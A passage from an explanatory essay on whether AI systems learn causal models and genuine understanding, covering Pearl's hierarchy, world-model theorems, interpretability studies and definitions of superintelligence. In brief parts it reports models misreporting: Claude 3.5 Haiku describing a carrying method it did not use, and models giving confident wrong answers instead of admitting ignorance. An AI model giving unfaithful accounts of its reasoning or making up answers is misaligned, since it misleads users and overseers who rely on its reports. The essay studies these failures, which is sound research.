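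Pearl put reinforcement learning higher, at "level one and three-fourths", because a system that acts sees the results of its own interventions. After many games, a chess program can learn that one move wins more often than another. He said that it can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried, or about the joint effect of two actions it has tried only separately. The claim about untried moves is too strong, since a trained network can rate a move in a position that wasn't in its training data. But its rating may be wrong when causes combine in a new way.

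Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a system can get this far by only watching during training, as long as it can act later. Suppose an expert changes each part of an unfamiliar machine in turn, notes the effects, and then uses what she found to achieve a goal. A learner can easily copy her experiments, because the procedure is always the same. If it then carries out the procedure on a new machine, it will have the information it needs to achieve a goal there.

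They tested this with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The network learned to imitate an expert who intervened on each variable and then tried to make one of them as large as possible. In its training data, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then asked the network to maximize E in systems where E depended mostly on D, and its results were close to the best possible. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

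The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had learned only to predict text. In each task, the model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features were ever the answer. Chinchilla could then solve cases in which the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

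Pearl's argument assumes that a system that learns passively has only observational data. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that an account of an experiment describes an intervention even if the reader didn't perform it. Training text is full of such accounts, from scientific papers to descriptions of people fixing software. This reply doesn't refute the hierarchy, because the information about interventions was already in the data. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments were also small, and the networks they trained from scratch had an ideal expert to copy. The researchers expect active training to give better results.

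A later experiment reached the third level. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a transformer to predict the next token in generated text about 59,049 small causal systems, written in an invented language. For most systems, the text contained both the results of interventions and the answers to counterfactual questions, but for 1,000 it contained only the results of interventions. The transformer answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 with an average error of 0.016, compared with about 2.2 for a guess that ignored the question, and it couldn't have memorized the answers. The researchers could also change its answers in the expected way by editing its internal representation of a system.

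This is the kind of transfer that Pearl said ChatGPT lacked, though in a far simpler setting. Every system had four variables and followed the same type of equation, so the results of interventions were enough to determine the counterfactuals, unlike in the kidney stone example.

### Agents that cope with change

These experiments show that some networks can learn about causes. Two theorems from Google DeepMind state conditions under which an agent must have learned about them.

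Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a score. The score depends on the decision and on an environment of variables that affect one another. The theorem assumes the following:

- Each variable has a finite number of possible values, and the causal links form no loops.
- The decision doesn't change the environment, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk.
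- No single decision is best in all circumstances.
- The agent does well after any of a large set of changes to the environment. Somebody may fix a variable, shift its values or choose at random between such changes, and the agent knows which change has occurred but gets no chance to practise.

"Does well" means the agent's regret, the gap between its expected score and the best possible one, is at most δ. If δ is zero, the agent's decisions determine the full causal model of what affects the score, including which variables influence which and with what probabilities. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links. The result holds for almost all environments, except those where the numbers happen to cancel exactly.

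An agent that bets on whether a lawn is wet can show how the proof works. It scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. We want to find out what it has learned about a sprinkler, but we can only watch its bets. We tell it that we will turn the sprinkler on with probability *q* and otherwise cover the lawn to keep it dry. If the sprinkler, when on, wets the lawn with probability *p*, the chance of a wet lawn is *qp*, and the best bet is "wet" when *qp* is above one half. We raise *q* from 0 until the agent changes its bet. If it changes at *q* = 0.625, then 0.625*p* = 0.5, so *p* is 0.8.

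We can do the same with the sprinkler switched off. If the lawn is then wet with a different probability, the sprinkler affects the lawn. The general proof works back from the score in this way, one variable at a time. An agent with the wrong value for *p* would change its bet at the wrong point and score lower in some mixtures, which the assumption of low regret rules out.

The theorem partly supports Pearl. It implies that associations aren't enough for this kind of robustness, because many causal models fit the same associations and the agent has to have the right one. Richens and Everitt also stress that rewarding robustness doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. If the training data leave the causal links undetermined, no algorithm can produce a robust agent from them. But Pearl wanted people to build the causal model in by hand, and the theorem implies that this isn't necessary,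 because any method that produces a robust agent will also have produced the model.

### Agents that reach many goals

The second theorem drops the assumption that decisions don't affect the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently general agent must have an internal model of its environment. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

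Here the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. Its behaviour then determines an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

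$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again depends on finding the point at which the agent switches goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.8. We let the agent choose between two goals for ten pulls, that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 7, the second goal has a 68% chance of success, so the best agent pursues it. When *r* is 8, the first goal has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. If the best agent switches there, the probability that a pull opens the door must be between about 0.74 and 0.84, and more pulls would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but if it switched much too early or late, it would fail too often.

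The requirement comes from longer plans, in which an agent has to weigh one uncertain route against another, so it doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. An agent that wants a door open now only has to pick the lever that opens it more often. It can do this perfectly without its behaviour revealing how often either lever works.

This world model covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but it may leave out other causal facts. Suppose a factory's warning light is on exactly when its pump is overheating. An agent can plan well there without knowing whether the overheating turns on the light or the light's faulty wiring heats the pump. Once somebody removes the bulb, the agent will need to know which is true. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment.

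### From theorem to real systems

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about training language models to simulate the settings in which agents work, cites the second theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. This is true of agents that meet the theorem's conditions, but nobody has shown that any real agent meets them. The world isn't a short list of fully visible states with fixed probabilities, and current agents fail completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds further theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

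Some evidence suggests that the conditions needn't hold exactly. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from an agent's behaviour, and the model improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals. It is not known whether this would work in an environment as large as an office computer, let alone the outside world.

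The accuracy of the implied model depends on what the agent can do. With δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.8, the error bound is about 0.06 for goals of 101 steps and 0.006 for goals of 10,001 steps, so ten times the accuracy requires goals a hundred times as long. For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound for 101 steps is about 0.005, nearly five times as large. An agent could therefore be highly competent in this sense and know almost nothing about a one-in-a-thousand accident.

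It is also unclear whether having such a model amounts to comprehension. Richens and Everitt say that robust control requires "understanding", but they define understanding as having learned a causal model. The later paper claims only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model. It does not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or address what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

That caution is justified, because both theorems start from behaviour alone. A version of Block's table machine that listed the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the second theorem's conditions. We could extract an accurate world model from it by asking about levers and doors, but it would still fail Freeborn's test, because it doesn't use that model to find its answers. Real agents can't be such tables, but they needn't have one tidy model either. Freeborn suspects that deep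 networks usually have a "fractured understanding", made of fragments that are each reliable in a limited area and often don't match the natural variables of the subject.

Deutsch would probably object to this approach, because he says in an interview, *Deutsch Files III*, that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence without a theory of what it is. The two theorems do not depend on such a theory. They define an agent by its performance, so they apply to anything that performs well enough, whatever general intelligence turns out to be.

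His point about conjecture is harder to answer. In both theorems, the variables or states are given from the start, and the agent only has to learn how they are connected. Richens and Everitt explicitly set aside changes that introduce new variables, but some of the best explanations in science introduced them. Gregor Mendel's peas were round or wrinkled, and a perfect table of which plants produced which offspring would have predicted his results without containing the idea of a gene.

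## What tests and the inside of trained networks show

The theorems on world models start from an agent's behaviour, so they can't show how the agent finds its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking inside the network. They can record every number it calculates, change any of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. Their experiments provide the best evidence that learning algorithms can produce some comprehension, and much of the evidence that this comprehension is patchy.

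The usual tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to read some fact off the network's activations, the numbers the network calculates on the way to an output. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A thermometer and a thermostat both track a room's temperature, but you can tell that only the thermostat controls the heating by warming each one with your thumb. Similarly, to find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change it in the activations and check that the output changes as it should.

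Even a successful probe can mislead, because the input alone may be enough to predict the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked a finding that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are. For places in New York City, the best published probe scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Garg got 0.33 from the letters of the place names alone, without any language model. The finding held up better for places worldwide, as did another finding, that language models represent whether a statement is true. Probes trained on number comparisons correctly judged 97% of statements about Spanish–English translations, while predictions from the wording alone were no better than chance.

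### The Othello network

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, without the rules or a board, and had to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It did almost as well when the team removed every game with one of the four possible first moves from the training data and tested it on such games, so it hadn't simply memorized the games.

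A probe read the state of the board from the trained network's activations with errors on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for an untrained network. The team then changed the activations so that one disc on this internal board switched colour. In 1,000 test positions, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the change. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network was using its internal board to make its predictions.

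Li and colleagues' result was still open to doubt because they had needed a fairly complex probe, which might have computed part of the board itself. Simple probes got over 20% of the squares wrong. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that this was because of the labels. The network sorts discs into "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than into black and white. With those labels, a simple probe was right more than 99% of the time. Garg's check supports this result. Someone who knew who had placed each disc, but ignored all the changes of colour, would get 81% of the squares right on the "mine" and "theirs" labels, so the probe must be picking up the changes too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how these labels also make the edits simple. Pushing the activations for an empty square in the "mine"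 direction makes the network predict moves as if the player had a disc there.

In later work, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report that 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer follow short rules, such as "this square is empty, the next is theirs and the one beyond is mine". Switching off the units for one such pattern impaired the model's prediction of moves that depended on the pattern much more than its prediction of moves that were legal for another reason. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, got similar results with seven language models. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but 3% to 6% of the time when they had to produce two moves at once.

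On a model-based account, the network comprehends the state of an Othello board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) sensibly limits this conclusion. The edits show that the network acquired a representation and uses it for prediction, but not that it could discover the rules of another game.

### Grokking

Researchers have almost completely worked out how one small network works. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around to 0 at 113, as hours do on a clock, so that 100 + 20 = 7. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on about 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but nearly all the others wrong, so it had memorized the sums it saw. The team kept training it on the same sums, with a penalty on large weights. Thousands of rounds later, its score on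 the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

This late jump is called grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

The rule that the network had found treats each number as an angle. It picks a frequency *k* and turns the number *a* into the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. To add *a* and *b*, it calculates the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

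$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then gives every possible answer *c* the score

$$\sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high. The network uses five frequencies, and each gives high scores to different wrong answers, so only the right answer scores high on all of them.

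Nanda, Chan and colleagues recovered this rule from the weights. They noticed that many of the network's internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs ran from 0 to 112, and that only five frequencies mattered. The last layer worked with about ten quantities, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers replaced parts of the network with the formula, it performed as well as before and sometimes better, which indicates that the network actually uses the formula to compute its answers.

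*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the rule was already forming while the score on new sums was still poor, but the memorized answers masked its effect. The score jumped when training removed them. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), the rule and the memorized answers compete. When there are enough sums in the training set, the rule gets the same results with smaller weights than memorizing does, so the penalty on large weights favours it.

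Gradient descent can therefore turn a network that memorizes sums into one that uses a compact general rule, even though nobody supplied the rule or rewarded the network for getting unseen sums right. Beckmann and Queloz call this principled understanding. The network can't explain why the rule works, so it would fail a stricter standard that required an explanation. The task was also tiny and perfectly regular, and the network trained on the same sums thousands of times, whereas a language model trains on much of its text only once or a few times.

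### Concepts and plans in Claude

Language models are harder to analyze because each activation usually helps represent many unrelated things. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers separated millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. One feature, which Beckmann and Queloz use as their example of a concept, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. Another responded to transport links, including trains, tunnels and wormholes.

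The researchers then held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude kept steering conversations back to the bridge, and when asked about its physical form, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of saying that it had none. The feature clearly affects what the model says. But that setting is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence about everyday use than the Othello edits. After those edits, the network gave detailed and correct predictions for the altered board.

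Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studies a case closer to everyday use. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found a direct link between the two cities inside the model, but also a second route on which "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which then led to "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

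They also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as representing a goal ahead of time and shaping the words in between to reach it. Training on the next token therefore doesn't stop a model from planning further ahead. But Anthropic's method traces a simplified copy of the model, and the team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

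### Orbits without gravity

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. To see whether it had learned Newton's law, they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, then had a program search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

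$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true positions, speeds and masses led to Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. It never built a good map of space, and without one it couldn't calculate distances. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training. With the past 100 positions as input, their network represented the shape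 of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. Limiting the input to the last two positions reversed this result.

So the same kind of network can learn something closer to Kepler's account or to Newton's, depending on what it is given. The Keplerian version also made better long-range predictions, because it averaged out the noise, so training a network only to predict orbits does little to favour Newton's account. That is a fair defence of gradient descent, but it supports Vafa's main point that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the underlying law. Liu's evidence comes from probes, which show that the force is present in the network but not that the network uses it.

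Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They trained networks further on small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike. It seemed to keep track of which moves were legal and to represent the rest of the board less clearly. Yet it learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained transformer, so it must have had more to build on than a list of legal moves.

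What a network learns also depends on the games it is trained on. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) recount that a network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. They found that the network trained on random games mostly follows the rules, although its chance of an illegal move rises to about 7% near the end of a game.

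Part of this dispute is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) notes that interpretability researchers now often use the term for any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the world. The Othello network has a world model in this sense. Vafa's team also requires that the network rely on that state when it learns something new.

They also gave a smaller test to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. No one seems to have published a repeat with the models of late 2026. A current agent that can write and run a program would probably find the inverse-square pattern in ten exact values, but that would test its skill at data analysis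 more than what it had learned from training on orbits.

### Definitions without use

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) measured how often models can define a concept but not use it, a failure they call Potemkin understanding. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. The team then asked them to recognize, produce or edit examples of the concepts they had defined. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance, the models scored 0.55 at recognizing examples. They failed about 40% of the time at producing and editing them.

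People also make such mistakes. A student may define a sonnet and then write one with thirteen lines. But when we give exams, we assume that someone who can answer a few well-chosen questions can usually do other tasks that require the same knowledge. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a test designed for people is valid for a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble ours.

They also had each model judge examples it had produced itself. GPT-4o often contradicted itself, scoring 0.64 on the same scale, whereas o3-mini, which had more training in step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.03. The fault evidently varies among language models. o3-mini's score doesn't show that it had the concepts right, because a model can be consistently wrong. The 2025 rates are unlikely to hold for the models of late 2026, which are much better at using concepts, but nobody seems to have published the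 same test on them.

### Sums by rule of thumb

In the 2024 paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues studied how several language models do simple sums. They found that many separate units each followed a crude rule, such as becoming active when the answer lay in a certain range, and the models produced the right answer because it satisfied the most rules. They found neither a table of memorized answers nor the method taught in schools.

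Anthropic's 2025 study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes. One produced an estimate near 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, which is the standard textbook method but not the one it had used.

This is a problem for anyone who uses explanations to test comprehension, but it doesn't show that the model can't add. Rough rules can combine into an exact method, and people who are quick at mental arithmetic also use shortcuts. The rules should fail on very long numbers, where they no longer cover every case. Current models can avoid this by writing out the steps or running a calculator program. That makes their answers more reliable, but it doesn't show whether their internal arithmetic has become any more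 unified.

Kumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that gradient descent itself favours fragmented representations. They compared pairs of tiny networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the finished picture. Changing one weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while the same sort of change in the trained network usually distorted the whole picture. Kumar's team calls the trained network's internal structure a "fractured entangled representation" because it splits up what belongs together, such as the two sides of a face, and mixes up what doesn't.

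The comparison shows that a network can produce a perfect output even when its internal structure is disorganized. But each network learned only a single picture, so nothing in its training favoured learning that faces have two similar halves. A language model has to handle many variations, which should favour reusable parts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models have the same defect, but they didn't demonstrate it, and it remains unproven for the models of late 2026.

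### Long puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They tested the models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, it takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy dropped sharply with more, and they almost never solved the puzzle with ten. They also wrote less reasoning when the puzzles became very hard, although they had room for more, and they did no better when the researchers gave them the method.

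A solver can suddenly start failing at larger puzzles without understanding them any less. If it gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time, it has a 77% chance of solving the puzzle with eight discs, which takes 255 moves, and a 36% chance with ten, which takes 1,023. With fifteen discs, it has almost no chance. Most people who understand the puzzle perfectly would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

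In a widely shared reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, yet Apple's team had counted them as failures by the models. He also reported that models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs. Lawsen later said that his reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but he was right about the impossible puzzles. When a Spanish team then repeated the experiments, the models solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs of travellers when a solution existed, but they still failed at the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they worked in stages.

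Apple also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only eleven. A fixed error rate per move can't produce that difference. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and appears all over the internet, so the model had probably learned a lot about that puzzle specifically.

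The collapse has proved easy to avoid. Later in 2025, a team led by Elliot Meyerson solved the puzzle with twenty discs, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They asked a small language model for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers, so the reliability came from the surrounding program. Today's agents work for hours on long tasks with similar help from tools and tests, so it is no longer plausible that they are generally unable to carry out long plans. Whether the models of late 2026 could write out all 1,023 moves unaided is a narrower question, mostly about their accuracy.

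### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A well-documented failure of current models is giving a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they do this on the questions they don't answer correctly. In November 2026, it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

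These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 10 gives about six wrong answers. One that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 11% of the other 60 gives about seven. A model that refused every question would score 0%, the best possible result.

The figures bear on one part of comprehension, the ability to tell what one has grasped from what one hasn't. They don't measure how well a model understands physics or law. A student who fills in every blank on an exam may know more than one who leaves some empty. A low rate could come from self-knowledge or from general caution, and distinguishing the two would require the model's score on the questions it could have answered. The gap between 59% and 4% among models released in the same season suggests that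 guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model, and isn't an unavoidable result of predicting text.

Anthropic's tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives an idea of the mechanism. Features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names switched them off. This happened with the name Michael Jordan but not with an invented name. When a name was familiar but the model had little information about the person, it tended to make things up, because the familiar name still switched off the features for declining.

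### Real but fractured

Freeborn thinks it is reasonable both to ask how such systems could do so much without understanding and to ask how they could fail so oddly if they had any. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep networks often do understand, but fall short of the scientific ideal in three ways. Their internal variables don't match the natural ones, they don't explicitly derive their models from something more basic, and they don't explain many facts with a few principles. Newton's laws cover both cannonballs and planets, so evidence about one counts as evidence about the other. In a fractured system, each piece may be right about its own cases without being evidence for the others.

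A small network trained on modular addition uses trigonometry where a child would count. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by two parallel routes, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit. It also uses two routes to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, one that first identifies Texas and one that goes directly from Dallas to Austin. Vafa's transformer, trained on planetary orbits, produced a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Models in the Potemkin study often defined concepts correctly but failed to apply them.

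However, if we explain every success by a good fragment and every failure by a missing one, no result could count against the hypothesis. For it to be useful, we must be able to use it to predict where a system will fail. One test would be to correct a model's mistake in one place and see whether related answers improve, as they should if they depend on a common principle. Freeborn also developed his account for neural networks in general and deliberately set language models aside, because one would first have to ask how well they understand language and only then what they learn about the world from it.

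He thinks that the physicist's tacit skill at catching a ball also rests on a collection of rough regularities, so fragments aren't peculiar to machines. Nothing in his account makes the fragmentation permanent, either. The adding network replaced thousands of memorized sums with one rule, and Liu and colleagues got their network to learn forces instead of ellipses by changing the input available to it. His diagnosis fairly describes many of the networks that researchers have looked inside, but it doesn't set a limit on what learning algorithms can produce.

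### Better tests

Melanie Mitchell, who wrote with David Krakauer about the debate, thinks we still can't measure machine cognition properly. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists can't assume that a subject who gets the right answer got it in the human way, so they design experiments to rule out other explanations.

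She warns of a mistake people made in the early 1900s about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, and his owner believed that he could calculate. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans failed. He had been watching for the slight movements people made when he reached the right number.

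Tests of whether language models can keep track of other people's beliefs show why such controls matter. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which GPT-4 did as well as people, or better, on published tests that its training data probably contained. When other researchers wrote new questions from scratch, it scored about ten percentage points below people but still better than chance. The published tests therefore overstated GPT-4's ability, though memorization doesn't fully explain its performance.

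Mitchell's case doesn't depend on AI being weak. She made it in a conversation that also covered recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics. A new proof can't have been in the training data, so it rules out plain recall, which a correct answer to an old exam question doesn't. But it doesn't show which other problems the system could solve, or whether it would notice if someone changed a condition that the proof needs. Pfungst could find out what Hans relied on without studying the horse's brain, because he controlled what the questioner knew. The equivalent for a language model is controlling its training data, and for the leading models only the developers can do that.

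## What counts as superintelligence

To test for comprehension, researchers have to rule out other ways of getting the right answer, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. To test for superintelligence, they only need to look at results, but they have to decide which tasks count and how far a machine has to beat humans at them.

### Good and Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that would "far surpass" even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He added that it could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which now looks like a good guess. He thought it would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

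In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he changed the definition to an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

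Good allowed no exceptions, so a machine that outdid us at everything except writing jokes would meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's. Bostrom's 1998 version also sets a standard that no person meets, because the machine has to beat the best chess player at chess and the best diplomat at diplomacy. Neither man put a number on "far" or "greatly". In some fields, such as noughts and crosses, a machine can't be far better than people because a careful child already plays perfectly.

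Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would do about as well as a person at nearly everything. It would probably be better than us at some things from the start, since computers already calculate faster and remember more. But it wouldn't be superintelligent if its science and judgment were only as good as ours.

Superhuman skill in one field isn't enough for superintelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

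Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, and neither he nor Good mentions comprehension in his definition. Good did think that engineers would have to represent meaning in some physical form to build such a machine. He also suspected that the evolutionary function of understanding is economy, which is close to Freeborn's idea that understanding compresses data. On Good's view, comprehension may be a means to superintelligence, but a machine without it could still meet both definitions.

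### Faster, more numerous or better minds

Speed superintelligence, one of three forms described in Bostrom's book, does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* gives the example of a machine that takes an hour to arrive at general relativity, which took Einstein a decade. That machine would think about 88,000 times as fast as Einstein. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book, reports Bostrom's figure that digital components can run ten million times faster than neurons. Such a mind would find the outside world very slow and would still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial.

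A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Leo and Pablo's encyclopedia entry *Collective superintelligence* adds that its overall performance across many very general domains must far exceed that of any current cognitive system. This excludes today's companies and universities. Bostrom had already excluded them in 1998 because they aren't intellects and you can't have a conversation with "the scientific community".

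How much a larger group gains depends on how well it can divide the work. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. He blamed poor organization, saying that scientists can't keep up with one another's work. Another commenter blamed the lack of easy discoveries. He had done a simple experiment on graphene, and said each one after it was much harder. Copies of a program might keep up with one another's work by sharing memories, but they would still face a lack of easy discoveries.

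A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Bostrom compares the difference to the one between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee wouldn't discover calculus in a thousand years, and neither would a thousand chimpanzees. He thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so all three could accomplish the same things in the long run.

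### Legg and Hutter's measure

These definitions don't include a way to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter built one from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment might be a game, a maze or a job, as long as it responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

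$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple hypotheses. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. An agent that predicts 10 should do better on average, and the weights ensure that it gets a higher score.

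Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, the agent presses one of two buttons, and the right-hand one always gives a reward. In the second, it plays chess. Let the shortest programs for these environments be 3 and 10 bits long. Real chess would need far more than 10 bits, but small numbers are easier to follow. Now compare two agents, a simple learner that repeats whatever was rewarded before and a chess machine that presses buttons at random.

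| | Button game (weight 1/8) | Chess (weight 1/1,024) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
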